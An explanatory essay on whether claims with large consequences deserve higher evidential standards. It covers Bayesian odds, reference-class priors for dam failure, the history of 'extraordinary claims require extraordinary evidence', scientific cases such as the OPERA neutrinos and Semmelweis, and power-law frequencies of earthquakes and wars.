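# Should claims with large implications be held to higher evidential standards?

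## What makes a claim large, and how evidence changes belief

The more a claim would matter if it were true, the more evidence many people ask for. This habit, the size heuristic, resembles the well-known slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in 1979 while discussing reports of levitation, alien visitors and other paranormal events. People also apply the heuristic to forecasts of war, financial collapse and technological disaster, and they disagree about whether it is good reasoning. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, one writer advised using "bigness of claim" to decide how much evidence to ask for. Another replied that this advice was false as an account of how people ought to form beliefs. To judge the heuristic, we need to know what "big" means and what the extra evidence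 is for.

### Four senses of a large claim

Sagan never defined "extraordinary". In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) blames that omission for much of the slogan's misuse. People who call a claim extraordinary, or big, can mean at least four things.

People who call a claim large may mean that it is improbable. Suppose a neighbour says that her ticket has won the national lottery. Her win is physically possible, and somebody wins most weeks, but her own chance was one in many millions. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was writing about improbability in this sense when he said in 1812 that more extraordinary events need stronger proofs. His example was an urn holding a million balls, only one of them black. A claim is improbable in this sense if it is unlikely given everything known before the new evidence arrives, and what is known varies from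 person to person. Deming imagines someone who has spent a whole life in the tropics and hears for the first time that water can turn solid.

A claim may also contradict a well-tested theory, as when a man swears that he let go of a lump of lead and it stayed in the air. The lead example comes from David Hume's essay on miracles. Deming thinks that only claims of this sort deserve the word "extraordinary", and that novelty alone is not enough. Before the first aeroplane, people had watched countless heavy objects fall, but those objects had no engines or wings, so their falling was poor evidence against a flying machine.

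Deming then reads Hume as weighing evidence by counting observations, so that it would take a million and one observations of floating lead to outweigh a million of falling lead. Counting cannot be right in general, because how sharply an observation separates a claim from its rivals matters more than how many observations there are. By 1919, Newtonian mechanics had been supported by more than two centuries of observations. That year, astronomers on two eclipse expeditions measured starlight bending past the Sun, and physicists took those few measurements as important support for Einstein's rival theory. Most of the earlier observations fitted both theories about equally well, so they gave little reason to prefer one over the other.

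Other claims merely sound absurd. McMahon's *Carl Sagan was wrong* opens with the familiar claim that every minute you breathe in a few of the molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. That breath contained about 10^22 molecules, as does each of yours, and the atmosphere holds roughly 10^44. If the air has mixed well since 44 BC, each breath you take should contain about one of Caesar's molecules, so the claim is very probably true.

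Finally, a claim may be consequential, meaning that if it were true, it would change much of what people should do or affect very many people. For example, in a town that floods every few years, a neighbour might warn that the river will overflow by morning. Her claim is not improbable or absurd, and it contradicts no theory, but if she is right, hundreds of people should spend the night moving furniture or leaving.

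People often mix these senses when they argue. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, applies the word "extraordinary" to three different views. The first is the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that real and amazing devices may lie behind some UFO sightings. The second is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy cost the country trillions of dollars. The third is the belief, common among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or comparable ruin. Thorstad says he demands extraordinary evidence for such claims because they are unlikely. That reason fits the UFO claim well. It fits the Bank of Japan claim less well, since he grants that governments do sometimes get economic policy badly wrong and objects to the size of the figure and a non-economist's confidence in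 it. In the case of extinction, "extraordinary" can describe both how bad the outcome would be and how unlikely Thorstad takes it to be, but his argument depends only on the unlikelihood.

Geologists had a similar quarrel after some of them proposed that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago. Two critics called the idea an extraordinary claim and warned against "spectacular stories". Deming objects that the proposal had physical evidence, including iridium and glass spherules in sediments of the right age. Geologists still argue about whether the impact happened, but a spectacular claim isn't necessarily improbable.

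### Credence, priors and likelihood ratios

Bayesian epistemology, the study of how degrees of belief should respond to evidence, gives the link between improbability and evidence an exact form. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credence to betting: someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain should find $80 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if it does. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account.

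The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American mortality figures. Of the Americans who died during 2000, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who lived through the year. Learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 is therefore evidence that he or she died that year, with a likelihood ratio of about ten.

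The rule for combining a prior with evidence is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 in its favour has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

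Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year, and an inspector finds muddy water seeping out at its base, which is 1,000 times more likely at a dam that will fail this year than at one that will not. The prior odds of failure are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 9,999, or a probability of 1,000 in 10,999, about 9%.

The number is smaller than people often expect, and counting dams shows why. Out of 100,000 dams like this one, ten will fail. If the muddy water shows up at half of those, that makes five. It shows up at sound dams a thousandth as often, or at one in 2,000, but there are so many sound dams that this makes about fifty. So of the about 55 dams with muddy water, five will fail.

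The same figures show that evidence becomes "extraordinary" chiefly by being rare when the claim is false. If muddy water appeared at every failing dam instead of half of them, the likelihood ratio would only double, and the credence would rise to about 17%. If it appeared at one sound dam in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000, the ratio would be 10,000 and the credence would reach 50%. Two pieces of evidence that look alike can therefore differ in strength. A remark in the discussion of *Strong evidence is common*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to "fishy" hypotheses, for which impressive-looking evidence turns up more often even when they are false. An investment scheme's glossy record of past profits is weaker evidence than an identical record from an ordinary bank, because fraudsters produce such records too.

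In the same discussion Satvik Beri, who works in data science, describes two common mistakes in this calculation. Some people round strong evidence down to odds that feel reasonable, which leaves them underconfident. Others combine many small pieces of evidence and forget that the pieces depend on one another. Suppose a second inspector also reports muddy water at the dam. If both inspectors saw the same seep on the same afternoon, the second report adds almost nothing beyond assurance that the first was not a writing error. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 again would wrongly raise the credence from 9% to 99%.

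### Where the prior comes from

Bayes' rule requires a prior but does not supply one. Subjective Bayesians accept any starting credences that are consistent with the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also want them to be free from bias. In practice, people usually begin with a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar to the present one. For dams, Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, counted 2,694 failures, after correcting for missing old records, over about 5.6 million dam-years (a dam-year is one dam standing for one year). This is 0.00048 failures per dam-year, nearly five times the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example. The rate also varies widely by kind of dam. The last column below applies the rule to each rate, assuming for simplicity that the muddy water has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for every kind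 of dam.

| Reference class | Failures per dam-year (Dupuis and colleagues) | Prior, roughly | Credence after the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams 20–50 years old | 0.00026 | 1 in 3,800 | 21% |
| All US dams | 0.00048 | 1 in 2,100 | 32% |
| Dams in their first five years | 0.00183 | 1 in 550 | 65% |
| Timber dams | 0.00392 | 1 in 255 | 80% |

Two engineers could agree on everything the inspector saw and still reach estimates of 21% and 80%, because they had put the dam in different classes. A thirty-year-old timber dam belongs to three of these classes (timber dams, dams 20–50 years old and all US dams), and the records alone do not determine which one to use. Dupuis and colleagues add that their rates are only order-of-magnitude figures. They also gave minor failures the same weight as disasters, so someone worried only about catastrophic collapse would want a different count.

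Deming would allow much less of this borrowing from similar cases. He holds that if even one condition of an experiment changes, earlier failures no longer weigh against a new attempt. By that standard, engineers could not set a prior for any dam, since no two dams are the same. They do better by starting with similar dams and then adjusting. *Periodic Risk Review*, a guide to dam safety practice, has reviewers consider the historical failure rates of large dams together with whatever makes each kind of failure more or less likely at the dam under review. This adjustment takes judgement, and setting priors for events with no close precedent takes much more.

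### Belief, action and attention

A "higher standard" of evidence can apply to what we believe, what we act on, or what we spend time examining. It may be right for some of these and not for others.

For belief, extraordinary claims need no separate standard, because the odds rule already makes a claim with a low prior harder to establish. Evidence still counts when it falls short of establishing a claim. The muddy water does not show that the dam will fail, but it multiplies the odds by a thousand. The rule also sets no threshold above which a person is entitled to say "I believe it". Many Bayesians regard that question as secondary, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued for dropping it altogether. The credence is 9% whether the dam stands above a city or an empty valley, unless the size of the consequences is itself a clue to the prior or to how the evidence came about.

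An engineer who puts the chance of failure at 9% should believe that the dam will probably hold, but may still have good reason to lower the reservoir tonight. US dam agencies separate estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), staff first estimate how likely a failure is and what its consequences would be. The people responsible for the dam then weigh that estimate with costs and other factors, and decide whether to monitor more closely, investigate further, modify the structure or leave it alone. The usual guideline for the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 a year. The dam in the example started at that level, and after the inspection its chance of failure is about 900 times as high. The Bureau stresses that the figure is a guideline and not a strict criterion, because the risk estimates are approximate.

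Some talk of standards of evidence is about decisions of this kind. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry argue that the burden of proof, or which side in a dispute has to make its case, can be stated more rigorously in Bayesian decision theory, which takes into account both probabilities and how bad each mistake would be. Where to set the threshold for action, and how the stakes affect it, is a separate question.

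Examining a claim takes time whether or not the claim is true. In *leogao's Shortform*, leogao, the LessWrong writer who recommended "bigness of claim", gives flat-earthers as an example. With enough effort leogao could almost certainly refute them in full, but "this would be a huge waste of time", so people need rough rules for rejecting many claims without examining them. One reader replied that a couple of facts, such as commercial flights that cross the poles, would refute flat-earthers quickly. That is fair for the flat Earth, but many false claims take much longer to refute. And leogao concedes that someone who rejects every claim without examining it will miss the one that matters.

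Declining to examine a claim is not evidence against it. Someone who leaves a flat-earth pamphlet unread saves time but learns nothing new about the shape of the Earth. Large consequences can even be a reason to examine a claim more closely. A family living below a dam should read the dam inspector's report before the pamphlet, even if they think the dam is very unlikely to fail.

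## Improbable claims and consequential claims

The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" began as a rule about improbable events, mainly miracles. People now also use it against claims that would be disruptive if true but are not improbable.

### From miracles to flying saucers

Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), argues that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence, and applies this principle to testimony. We trust witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. When someone reports an event unlike anything we have seen, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of the world, and each weakens the other. Hume thinks an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost "reasoned justly", because ice resembled nothing he knew. Very strong testimony could still have changed his mind, since he had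 no experience of cold countries to contradict it. A miracle, which Hume defines as a violation of the laws of nature, is harder to establish, because the same uniform experience that supports those laws counts against it. Testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

More than sixty years later, Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, defined an extraordinary event as one that belongs to a class with very few members. Drawing the odd ball from his urn of a million is extraordinary because we sort the balls by colour, and one class has a single member. Drawing the number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbers is just as improbable, but it seems ordinary because nobody had singled out that number beforehand. Laplace reasoned that the less likely a reported event is, the more likely it becomes, by comparison, that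 the witnesses are lying or mistaken. But he thought that improbable events could be proved. He would not believe a man who claimed to have thrown a hundred dice and seen them all land on the same face, but he would accept the result if he had watched the throw himself, examined the circumstances and called in other witnesses.

In the nineteenth century, religious writers used the idea that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence against one another. Loxton (2012), in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, found a critic of the Quakers in 1824 demanding extraordinary proofs from their female prophets, and Christian authors arguing that Christ's miracles were the proof his claims required. Joseph Rinn, a friend of Harry Houdini who spent decades exposing spirit mediums, was telling newspapers by 1906 that wonderful phenomena need wonderful evidence. A 1911 book defending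 spirit photography contains almost the modern wording, and its author believed his photographs met that standard.

The sociologist Marcello Truzzi brought the idea to the modern sceptical movement. In a 1975 letter, which Loxton quotes, Truzzi compared a witness who reports seeing two men shaking hands with one who reports seeing two men floating in the air. He wrote that the second witness needs more support because believing the report would require a radical change in our view of nature. Sagan's version had appeared in the *Washington Post* by December 1977, according to *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a post to a linguists' mailing list. Sagan's 1979 book *Broca's Brain* made his version famous.

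In 1976 Truzzi applied the word "extraordinary" to claims that were "revolutionary in their implications for established scientific generalizations". Two years later, as Deming notes, he said that something is extraordinary when it is unexpected. The 1976 definition refers only to implications for well-tested science. Without that qualification, the maxim seems to cover anything with revolutionary implications, including a tsunami warning or a cheap new drug.

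### What the odds rule demands

On a Bayesian reading, the maxim follows from the odds rule. Suppose a claim has a prior of p, and we want to know how strong the evidence must be to raise our credence to c. Rearranging the rule gives

required likelihood ratio = [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p].

To reach a credence of 90%, a claim with a prior of 1 in 5 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of 8,991, and a claim with a prior of one in a million needs about nine million. For a credence above 50%, the requirement is a version of Hume's test, in which a report of an event must be more likely to have come from the event than from a lie or a mistake.

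The odds rule has no term for what would happen if a claim were true, so it gives no reason to count large consequences in themselves against the claim.

The rule also limits how much proof a person may ask for. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* (So8res, 2016) includes a story from someone whose colleague, a senior manager, complained that a new employee was not getting his work done. The storyteller liked the employee, had recently recommended him to the board, and was tempted to ask for more proof. But bad hires are common. The storyteller put the prior odds that the employee was failing at 1 to 4, and judged the manager's complaint ten times more likely if he was. That makes the odds 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%. The complaint was unwelcome and required action, but it was not improbable enough to need extraordinary evidence.

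### How ordinary evidence can be very strong

In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu argues that we encounter evidence with likelihood ratios in the millions all the time in everyday life. Someone once asked Xu his name, and he said "Mark Xu". Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger had that name were, generously, one to a million. Afterwards, Xu guesses, the other person would have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence showed the same name. Going from 1:1,000,000 to 20:1 means that his two-word answer had a likelihood ratio of 20 million.

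One of Laplace's examples shows how this can happen. Someone draws a number from an urn containing the numbers 1 to 1,000, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was 79. If another number was drawn, the witness is lying, and a liar with no favourite among the 999 wrong numbers would rarely choose 79. The announcement therefore raises the credence in 79 from 0.1% to 90%.

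Laplace then varies the example. In one version, the witness has bet on 79 and gains by announcing it, so he names that number in one lie out of nine. In another, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports white. A witness who sees a black ball and lies can only report white. In every row of the table, the prior is 1 in 1,000 and the witness tells the truth nine times in ten.

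| Report | Chance of hearing it if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number 79", from a witness with nothing to gain | 1 in 9,990 | 8,991 | 90% |
| "Number 79", from a witness who bet on it | 1 in 90 | 81 | 7.5% |
| "The white ball" | 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.9% |

Xu's name is like the number 79 in the first row. If 20 strangers out of 21 give their real names, and false names are as varied as real ones, the likelihood ratio is exactly Xu's figure of 20 million. One commenter on Xu's post said that they would be suspicious if he had introduced himself as "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Jokers and impostors are much more likely to choose a famous name. Suppose that this name is as rare as Xu's, but that one false introduction in a thousand uses it. Because deceit is more likely with this name, the likelihood ratio is a thousand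 times smaller, at 20,000, and the credence that the name is real is only about 2%.

Another commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that every kind of evidence can justify only so much confidence. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, then checking someone's licence can never justify being more than 99.9% sure of their name.

So a tiny prior is no reason to give up on finding enough evidence, but the strength of the evidence has to be worked out in each case. Xu suggests that a stock trader might find it easy to get the evidence, about 200 to 1 by his estimate, needed to be 50% confident of being in the top 1%. Satvik Beri replied that a hedge fund's results over five years barely predict its results over the next five. Several years of profits may therefore be much weaker evidence of skill than a two-word introduction is of someone's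 name.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which part of this calculation the maxim should refer to. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, Hanson says that the maxim suits any subject on which people too easily claim more than their evidence can justify. Such unreliable testimony lowers the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky wanted to use the maxim for claims with very low priors. Neither unreliable testimony nor a low prior is the same thing as large consequences, although people may have more reason to exaggerate when more is at stake.

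### Priors that protect the status quo

In *Beware Change-Blocking Priors*, Hanson argues that people often use the maxim against claims mainly because they would change a lot. He does not object to people who only mean that low priors call for strong evidence. Others, however, are judging a claim by how much it would alter social arrangements, personal habits and practical beliefs. He says sceptics have used the maxim this way against high-intensity interval training, a laboratory origin for COVID, and the view that extra medical care does people little good.

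Hanson explains this reasoning by comparing beliefs to goods in a warehouse. The owner wants every item to cost more to steal than it is worth, so the most valuable items need the strongest locks. Similarly, if academic groups form an alliance and each group's funding depends on some belief, the alliance will want everyone to start with a strong prior against any new claim that would cause many of them to lose their grants. The more funding the claim threatens, the stronger the prior. People outside the alliance may go along with this because changing one central belief can require tediously rethinking many others. Hanson calls these "change-blocking priors" and thinks academics enforce them by excluding and disparaging colleagues who explore the alternatives.

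He objects that a claim can have large implications without having a low prior, given everything else we know. Claims with large implications and only modestly low priors are among the best to study, because a researcher has a fair chance of learning something that matters. Change-blocking priors drive researchers away from the most useful questions.

Hanson makes an exception for claims that undermine well-established deep theories. He does not explain it at length, but the odds rule accounts for it. A theory like relativity has passed many tests of different kinds. If a new claim contradicts it, either the claim is wrong or all those successes need another explanation, which is hard to find. The conflict is therefore a reason to give the claim a low prior, however much or little it would affect daily life if true.

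Hanson's account of people's motives is plausible, but he does not document a case in which a research group raised its standards to protect its budget. There is also a more innocent explanation. When many jobs and habits depend on a belief, many people have relied on it and had a chance to notice if it failed. Someone who says "this would overturn everything we do" may be referring vaguely to that experience, which is real evidence. But the evidence is weak if people would have missed most failures. For example, doctors bled patients for two thousand years, and few compared the patients they bled with those they didn't.

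### Four scientific cases

In September 2011 the physicists of the OPERA experiment announced that particles called neutrinos seemed to be travelling faster than light. The neutrinos were sent 730 kilometres through rock from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team had timed some 16,000 of them over three years. If the neutrinos were in fact travelling at the speed of light, the odds against measuring such a gap were hundreds of millions to one, even allowing for random error and the known uncertainties in the measurements.

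The result contradicted special relativity. It also fitted badly with an observation from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light, although they carried much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos. In February 2012 the team reported a badly connected fibre-optic cable in its timing system. In March a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, found that the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light, within the precision of its instruments.

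Physicists were right to want a great deal of evidence, though not because of practical consequences, since hardly anyone's life would have changed. The case also shows that evidence can be much weaker than it looks. The odds of hundreds of millions to one accounted only for random error. If one precise timing experiment in a hundred contains a hidden fault that could mimic the effect, the likelihood ratio cannot be much more than a hundred.

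The claim of cold fusion was both improbable and consequential. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. If they had been right, the world might soon have had cheap and almost unlimited energy. The claim was improbable because fusing the heavy hydrogen in heavy water had given off neutrons in every case physicists had measured. One watt of heat from that reaction should come with about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed near the jar. Fleischmann and Pons reported millions of times fewer. Groups at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell could not reproduce the heat, and in November a panel for the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive.

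Hanson lists cold fusion among the claims that people resist because of their implications. People may have resisted it for that reason, but it also falls under his exception, so their resistance was justified whatever the motive. Deming disagrees, because he counts only earlier failures with identical apparatus against a claim. That test is too generous. Physicists had measured the same reaction many times elsewhere, so they could count the missing neutrons against cold fusion without having tried this particular apparatus.

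The discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers came closer to the kind of claim Hanson wants to protect. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, reported that they had examined the stomachs of 100 patients and found curved bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. If the bacteria were the cause, a short course of antibiotics could replace years of acid-reducing drugs for millions of people. Many doctors thought bacteria could not thrive in stomach acid, but no well-tested theory ruled this out, and pathologists had been reporting spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century.

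The early evidence was weaker than popular accounts suggest. Marshall and Warren also found the bacteria in 45 of the other 87 patients, so they were only about twice as common in people with duodenal ulcers. The bacteria might have caused ulcers, or they might have thrived in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer. In 1988, a trial of 100 patients by Marshall, Warren and colleagues provided much better evidence. Among patients whose bacteria had cleared, 21% of healed ulcers came back within a year, compared with 84% among those still infected. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize.

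Companies were earning a great deal from acid-reducing drugs, so Hanson's explanation may account for some of the delay. But doctors who held back in 1984 had ordinary reasons for caution, since the association could have meant several things. Doctors who still held back in the early 1990s had fewer reasons, although they also needed treatments that reliably cleared the infection.

Ignaz Semmelweis had stronger evidence at the start. He worked at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics. From 1841 to 1846 about 10% of mothers died in the clinic staffed by doctors and medical students, compared with about 4% in the clinic staffed by midwives. In March 1847 a colleague died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something from the corpses they dissected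 to the women they examined. In May he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate in the doctors' clinic, which had been at least 6% every year from 1841 to 1846, was down to 1.3% in 1848, about the same as in the midwives' clinic.

If Semmelweis was right, doctors had been killing their own patients, and every maternity hospital in Europe had to change its routine. The idea that doctors could carry childbed fever was not especially improbable, because Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen (1795) and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston (1843) had already argued for it. Many leading obstetricians still rejected Semmelweis's account. It was easier to reject because he waited until 1861 to publish it in full and insisted that decaying matter caused every case, when the medicine of his day recognised many causes. That stronger claim deserved a lower prior, but the case for washing hands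 did not depend on it.

### What the cases leave open

These examples show that some improbable claims matter little in practice, and that some claims with large consequences are not very improbable. They can't be used to estimate how often the size heuristic goes wrong, because people remember them for how they turned out. Hanson's list of ideas that once faced this kind of resistance includes meteorites, rogue waves, the platypus and continental drift, all of which turned out to be real, but few people keep a list of the disruptive medical ideas that came to nothing.

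In 1962 the American surgeon Owen Wangensteen reported that freezing the lining of the stomach relieved duodenal ulcers. The claim was consequential but not wildly improbable. Hospitals bought freezing machines and treated thousands of patients before a controlled trial, published in 1969, found that freezing worked no better than a sham procedure. Doctors would have been right to ask for more evidence because the treatment would change so much.

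People choose examples of conflict with theory just as selectively. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that the accepted rules of crystallography did not allow. He faced years of disbelief, but in 2011, a few weeks after the neutrino announcement, he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery.

To measure how well the heuristic has worked, someone would have to collect consequential claims made before anyone knew whether they were true, and estimate how probable each one was at the time. They could then count how many true claims a stricter standard would have delayed and how many false ones it would have stopped. Ten famous true claims that met with disbelief are compatible with almost any error rate, because they could be ten out of twenty claims or ten out of twenty thousand.

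### Can a claim and its denial both be too big?

There is also an argument against the size heuristic that does not depend on cases. It treats the heuristic as a rule about belief and tries to show that nobody could follow it consistently:

1. The size heuristic tells us to hold a lower credence in any consequential claim than the evidence alone supports.
2. If a claim is consequential, so is its denial.
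3. The heuristic therefore tells us to lower our credence in both.
4. The two credences must add up to one, so we cannot lower both.

In the earlier example of the dam with muddy water at its base, the evidence supported a 9% chance of failure and a 91% chance that the dam would hold. Suppose that an engineer halves both figures because so much depends on the answer, leaving her with a credence of 4.5% in failure and 45.5% in the dam holding. Given those credences, she should consider $4.50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the dam fails, and $45.50 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it holds. If she sells both, she collects $50 and is certain to pay out $100. Rescaling the credences so that they add up to one returns them to 9% and 91%, because a discount applied equally to both sides cancels out.

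Premise 2 is the doubtful one. It looks right if the town is already deciding whether to evacuate, since thousands of people should leave if the dam will fail, but should stay at home and avoid a dangerous night on the roads if it will hold. But on an ordinary evening, when nobody is thinking of leaving, being told that the dam will hold changes nothing. A defender of the heuristic can therefore reply that we should measure a claim's size by comparing its implications with the expected course of events. Then only the claim that the dam will fail is large enough to be discounted, and the credences in the two claims can still add up to one.

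This reply removes the inconsistency but creates other problems, including double counting. We expect the dam to hold because dams rarely fail, and the prior of 1 in 10,000 already reflects this. If the engineer divides the odds by ten again because a failure would be a large departure from what she expects, her credence falls from 9% to about 1%, even though she has learned nothing new about the dam.

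People can also disagree about what to expect by default. Suppose the reservoir has risen by a metre a day for a week. One engineer expects it to stay at its present level, and another expects it to keep rising. Each could call the other's prediction the large claim and ask for extra evidence, although both have seen the same gauge. They would do better to look at the weather forecast and the flow of the river.

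Measuring a claim's size from the expected course can hide what is at stake, even when everyone agrees on that course. In Vienna before 1847, everyone expected the doctors' clinic to go on losing about one mother in ten. By that measure, Semmelweis's claim was large and his critics' claim was small. But if people wrongly believed the critics, more than three hundred women a year would go on dying in that clinic alone. The reply's measure of size is really distance from present expectations and habits, so a rule built on it favours whatever people already do. Hanson found the same fault in change-blocking priors.

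The reply is more promising as a claim about how often things happen. A flood can do any amount of damage, and each larger amount can consistently be given a lower prior. Whether those priors are accurate depends on how often floods of each size occur. An engineer who starts from good records of past floods has already allowed for the rarity of large ones. Anyone who wants to lower the prior further because of a flood's size would have to show that large floods are overrepresented in the records.

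## Whether large effects and events are rarer than small ones

Defenders of the size heuristic argue that small things happen more often than large ones, so a claim that something large has happened or will happen should start with a lower prior. How much lower depends on how fast frequency falls as size grows, which researchers have measured for earthquakes and wars.

### Earthquakes

In the 1940s the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Their law is

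log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in some region and period, a reflects how active the region is, and b is the slope, usually close to 1. With a slope of 1, out of every thousand earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, about a hundred reach magnitude 6, ten reach 7 and one reaches 8.

Frohlich and Davis (1993), in *Teleseismic b values; or, much Ado about 1.0*, compared four catalogues of earthquakes and found that the slope, b, differed by 30% or more depending on the catalogue, the range of magnitudes and the method. With a slope of 1.3, only about one in 8,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more would reach magnitude 8. Corral and Serra, in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, found that a curve in which frequencies fall faster beyond about magnitude 9 fits the worldwide record better than a straight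 line does.

So a claim that the next earthquake will be enormous deserves a low prior. But the law doesn't make every claim about an enormous earthquake improbable. Seismologists record about one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more each year, so one will almost certainly strike somewhere in the next decade. A magnitude 4 earthquake is very unlikely to strike directly beneath a particular English village tonight, although it would cause little damage.

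Large earthquakes are rarer than small ones, but not by enough to offset their greater energy. Each one-point increase in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, while the number of earthquakes falls only tenfold. The few largest earthquakes therefore release most of the total energy.

### Wars

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found a similar pattern in what he called "deadly quarrels". The number of quarrels that kill x people falls as x grows, in proportion to x^(−α), a relationship called a power law. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), Richardson estimated α at about 2.4 for everything from murders to events with about 1,000 dead, and at about 1.5 for anything larger.

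Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analyzed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated a power-law exponent α of 1.53 ± 0.07. This estimate implies that the chance of a war exceeding a given death toll is proportional to that toll raised to the power −0.53, so wars ten times as deadly are about 3.4 times rarer.

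| Events | How much rarer when ten times as large | Expected total from the larger events, compared with the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrels with up to 1,000 dead (Richardson) | 25 times | 0.4 times |
| Earthquakes, by energy (slope b = 1) | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Wars with over 7,061 battle deaths (Clauset) | 3.4 times | 3 times |

Rare, large wars account for most war deaths. The median war between states killed about 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Among small quarrels, however, someone who wants to prevent deaths should worry more about the common ones.

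These figures also give a prior for another war on that scale. At the historical rate, about 28 wars a century exceed 7,061 battle deaths, and each has about a 1.6% chance of reaching 16.6 million. That makes the chance of at least one such war in a century about 37%. Clauset fitted many versions of the curve to allow for uncertainty about its shape, and got 43%.

Clauset's figure assumes that the process producing wars has not changed since 1823. Large wars, which he defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every six years before 1940 and about every 13 years afterwards. Many scholars interpret this as a "long peace". Clauset simulated histories in which the process stayed the same, and 62% of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last another century before it became statistically distinguishable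 from chance. His test could therefore easily miss a real change, and he admits that he can rule out only a dramatic one.

His critics searched directly for dates at which the distribution of war sizes shifted. Fagan and colleagues found shifts around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and 1994. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also picked 1950 as the most likely date. The method in *Pi-Change* (2026) keeps the two main breaks and drops several others, but its users had set it to favour 1914 and 1939, so its result is weak evidence for those dates.

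Part of the disagreement is about how to measure a war's size. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no clear decline in battle deaths per war, but a probable decline, most likely from 1947, when deaths are divided by world population. Clauset objects that dividing this way assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The per-person figure is a better guide to an individual's danger, while the raw figure is a better guide to how large wars get. Clauset's 43% is probably too high if the critics are right about 1950, but they don't dispute that wars vary enormously in size.

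People who rely on experience can also underestimate large events. Most samples of past wars include few or none of the very largest, so the average size of the wars in a sample is usually lower than the true average. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) estimated that the true average over two thousand years was considerably higher than the average of the recorded wars.

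### When the mechanism is known

A general frequency is an average over cases that may differ in observable ways. Suppose that one dam in 10,000 fails each year, one dam in 1,000 has a deep crack in its foundation, and cracked dams account for half of all failures. Among a million dams, 100 would fail each year. Fifty of those failures would be among the 1,000 cracked dams, a rate of 5%, and the other fifty would be among the 999,000 uncracked dams, a rate of about 1 in 20,000. Once an engineer finds a deep crack in a dam's foundation, the relevant rate for that dam is 5% rather than 1 in 10,000. Lowering the 5% because dam failures are rare would be double counting, since the overall failure rate was already used to calculate it.

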